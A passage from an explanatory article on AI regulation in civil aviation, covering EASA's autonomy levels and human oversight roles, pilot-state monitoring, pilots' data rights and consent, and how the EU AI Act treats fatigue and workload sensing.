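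In a summary of its approach for a meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) calls for the person to have a clear and workable role, including training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover. It states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Workload trials can help answer that question if they include failures that the crew doesn't expect.

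EASA's framework distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time (Level 3). EASA's June 2026 concept paper extends its guidance to Level 3, where the person may be elsewhere or absent altogether. Measuring the supervisor's workload can't establish safety at this level, because there may be no supervisor.

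Most of this is still years away. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 systems before 2035. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says it wants humans to remain the only decision-makers.

### Monitoring pilots at work

A live monitor would collect data on pilots' bodies for hours, and their employers might want that data. CORDIS's *Concept for Pilot State Monitoring system operation in commercial aviation* describes an EU research topic that involves collecting data on short and long flights. Grzeszczuk and colleagues acknowledge that operators may fear such tools will be used to evaluate and remove them.

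*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper by ECA and IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, lists data rights first among three urgent challenges. ECA told Halldale that anyone using pilots' data should need their specific collective consent, and that nobody should use the data for punishment or commercial exploitation.

Collective consent makes sense because European data protection law requires consent to be freely given, and working pilots may feel no freer to refuse than trainees do. But a collective agreement should still let individual pilots refuse to wear electrodes.

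The AI Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under its preamble, fatigue is not an emotion, and the example given is detecting fatigue in professional pilots. Workload probably isn't an emotion either, though the distinction is harder to make when a sensor responds to anxiety. If an airline used AI to evaluate its pilots from such recordings, that AI would be a high-risk system for managing staff, and the Act's oversight requirements would apply to it directly once they took effect.

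Privacy also conflicts with accuracy, so the monitor that pilots would accept most readily is likely to be less accurate. The life-support study favours models that need no personal background information, partly because operators may be more willing to accept them. But in Smith and colleagues' study, the models made larger errors on people whose data were not in the training set, and background information reduced those errors.

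One compromise is to process the signals in the cockpit, show the result only to the crew and delete the recordings after landing. This would prevent the airline from using the recordings against a pilot, but it would also prevent the developer from counting false alarms. Volunteers could provide recordings for that purpose under a separate agreement that bars the airline's managers from seeing the data.
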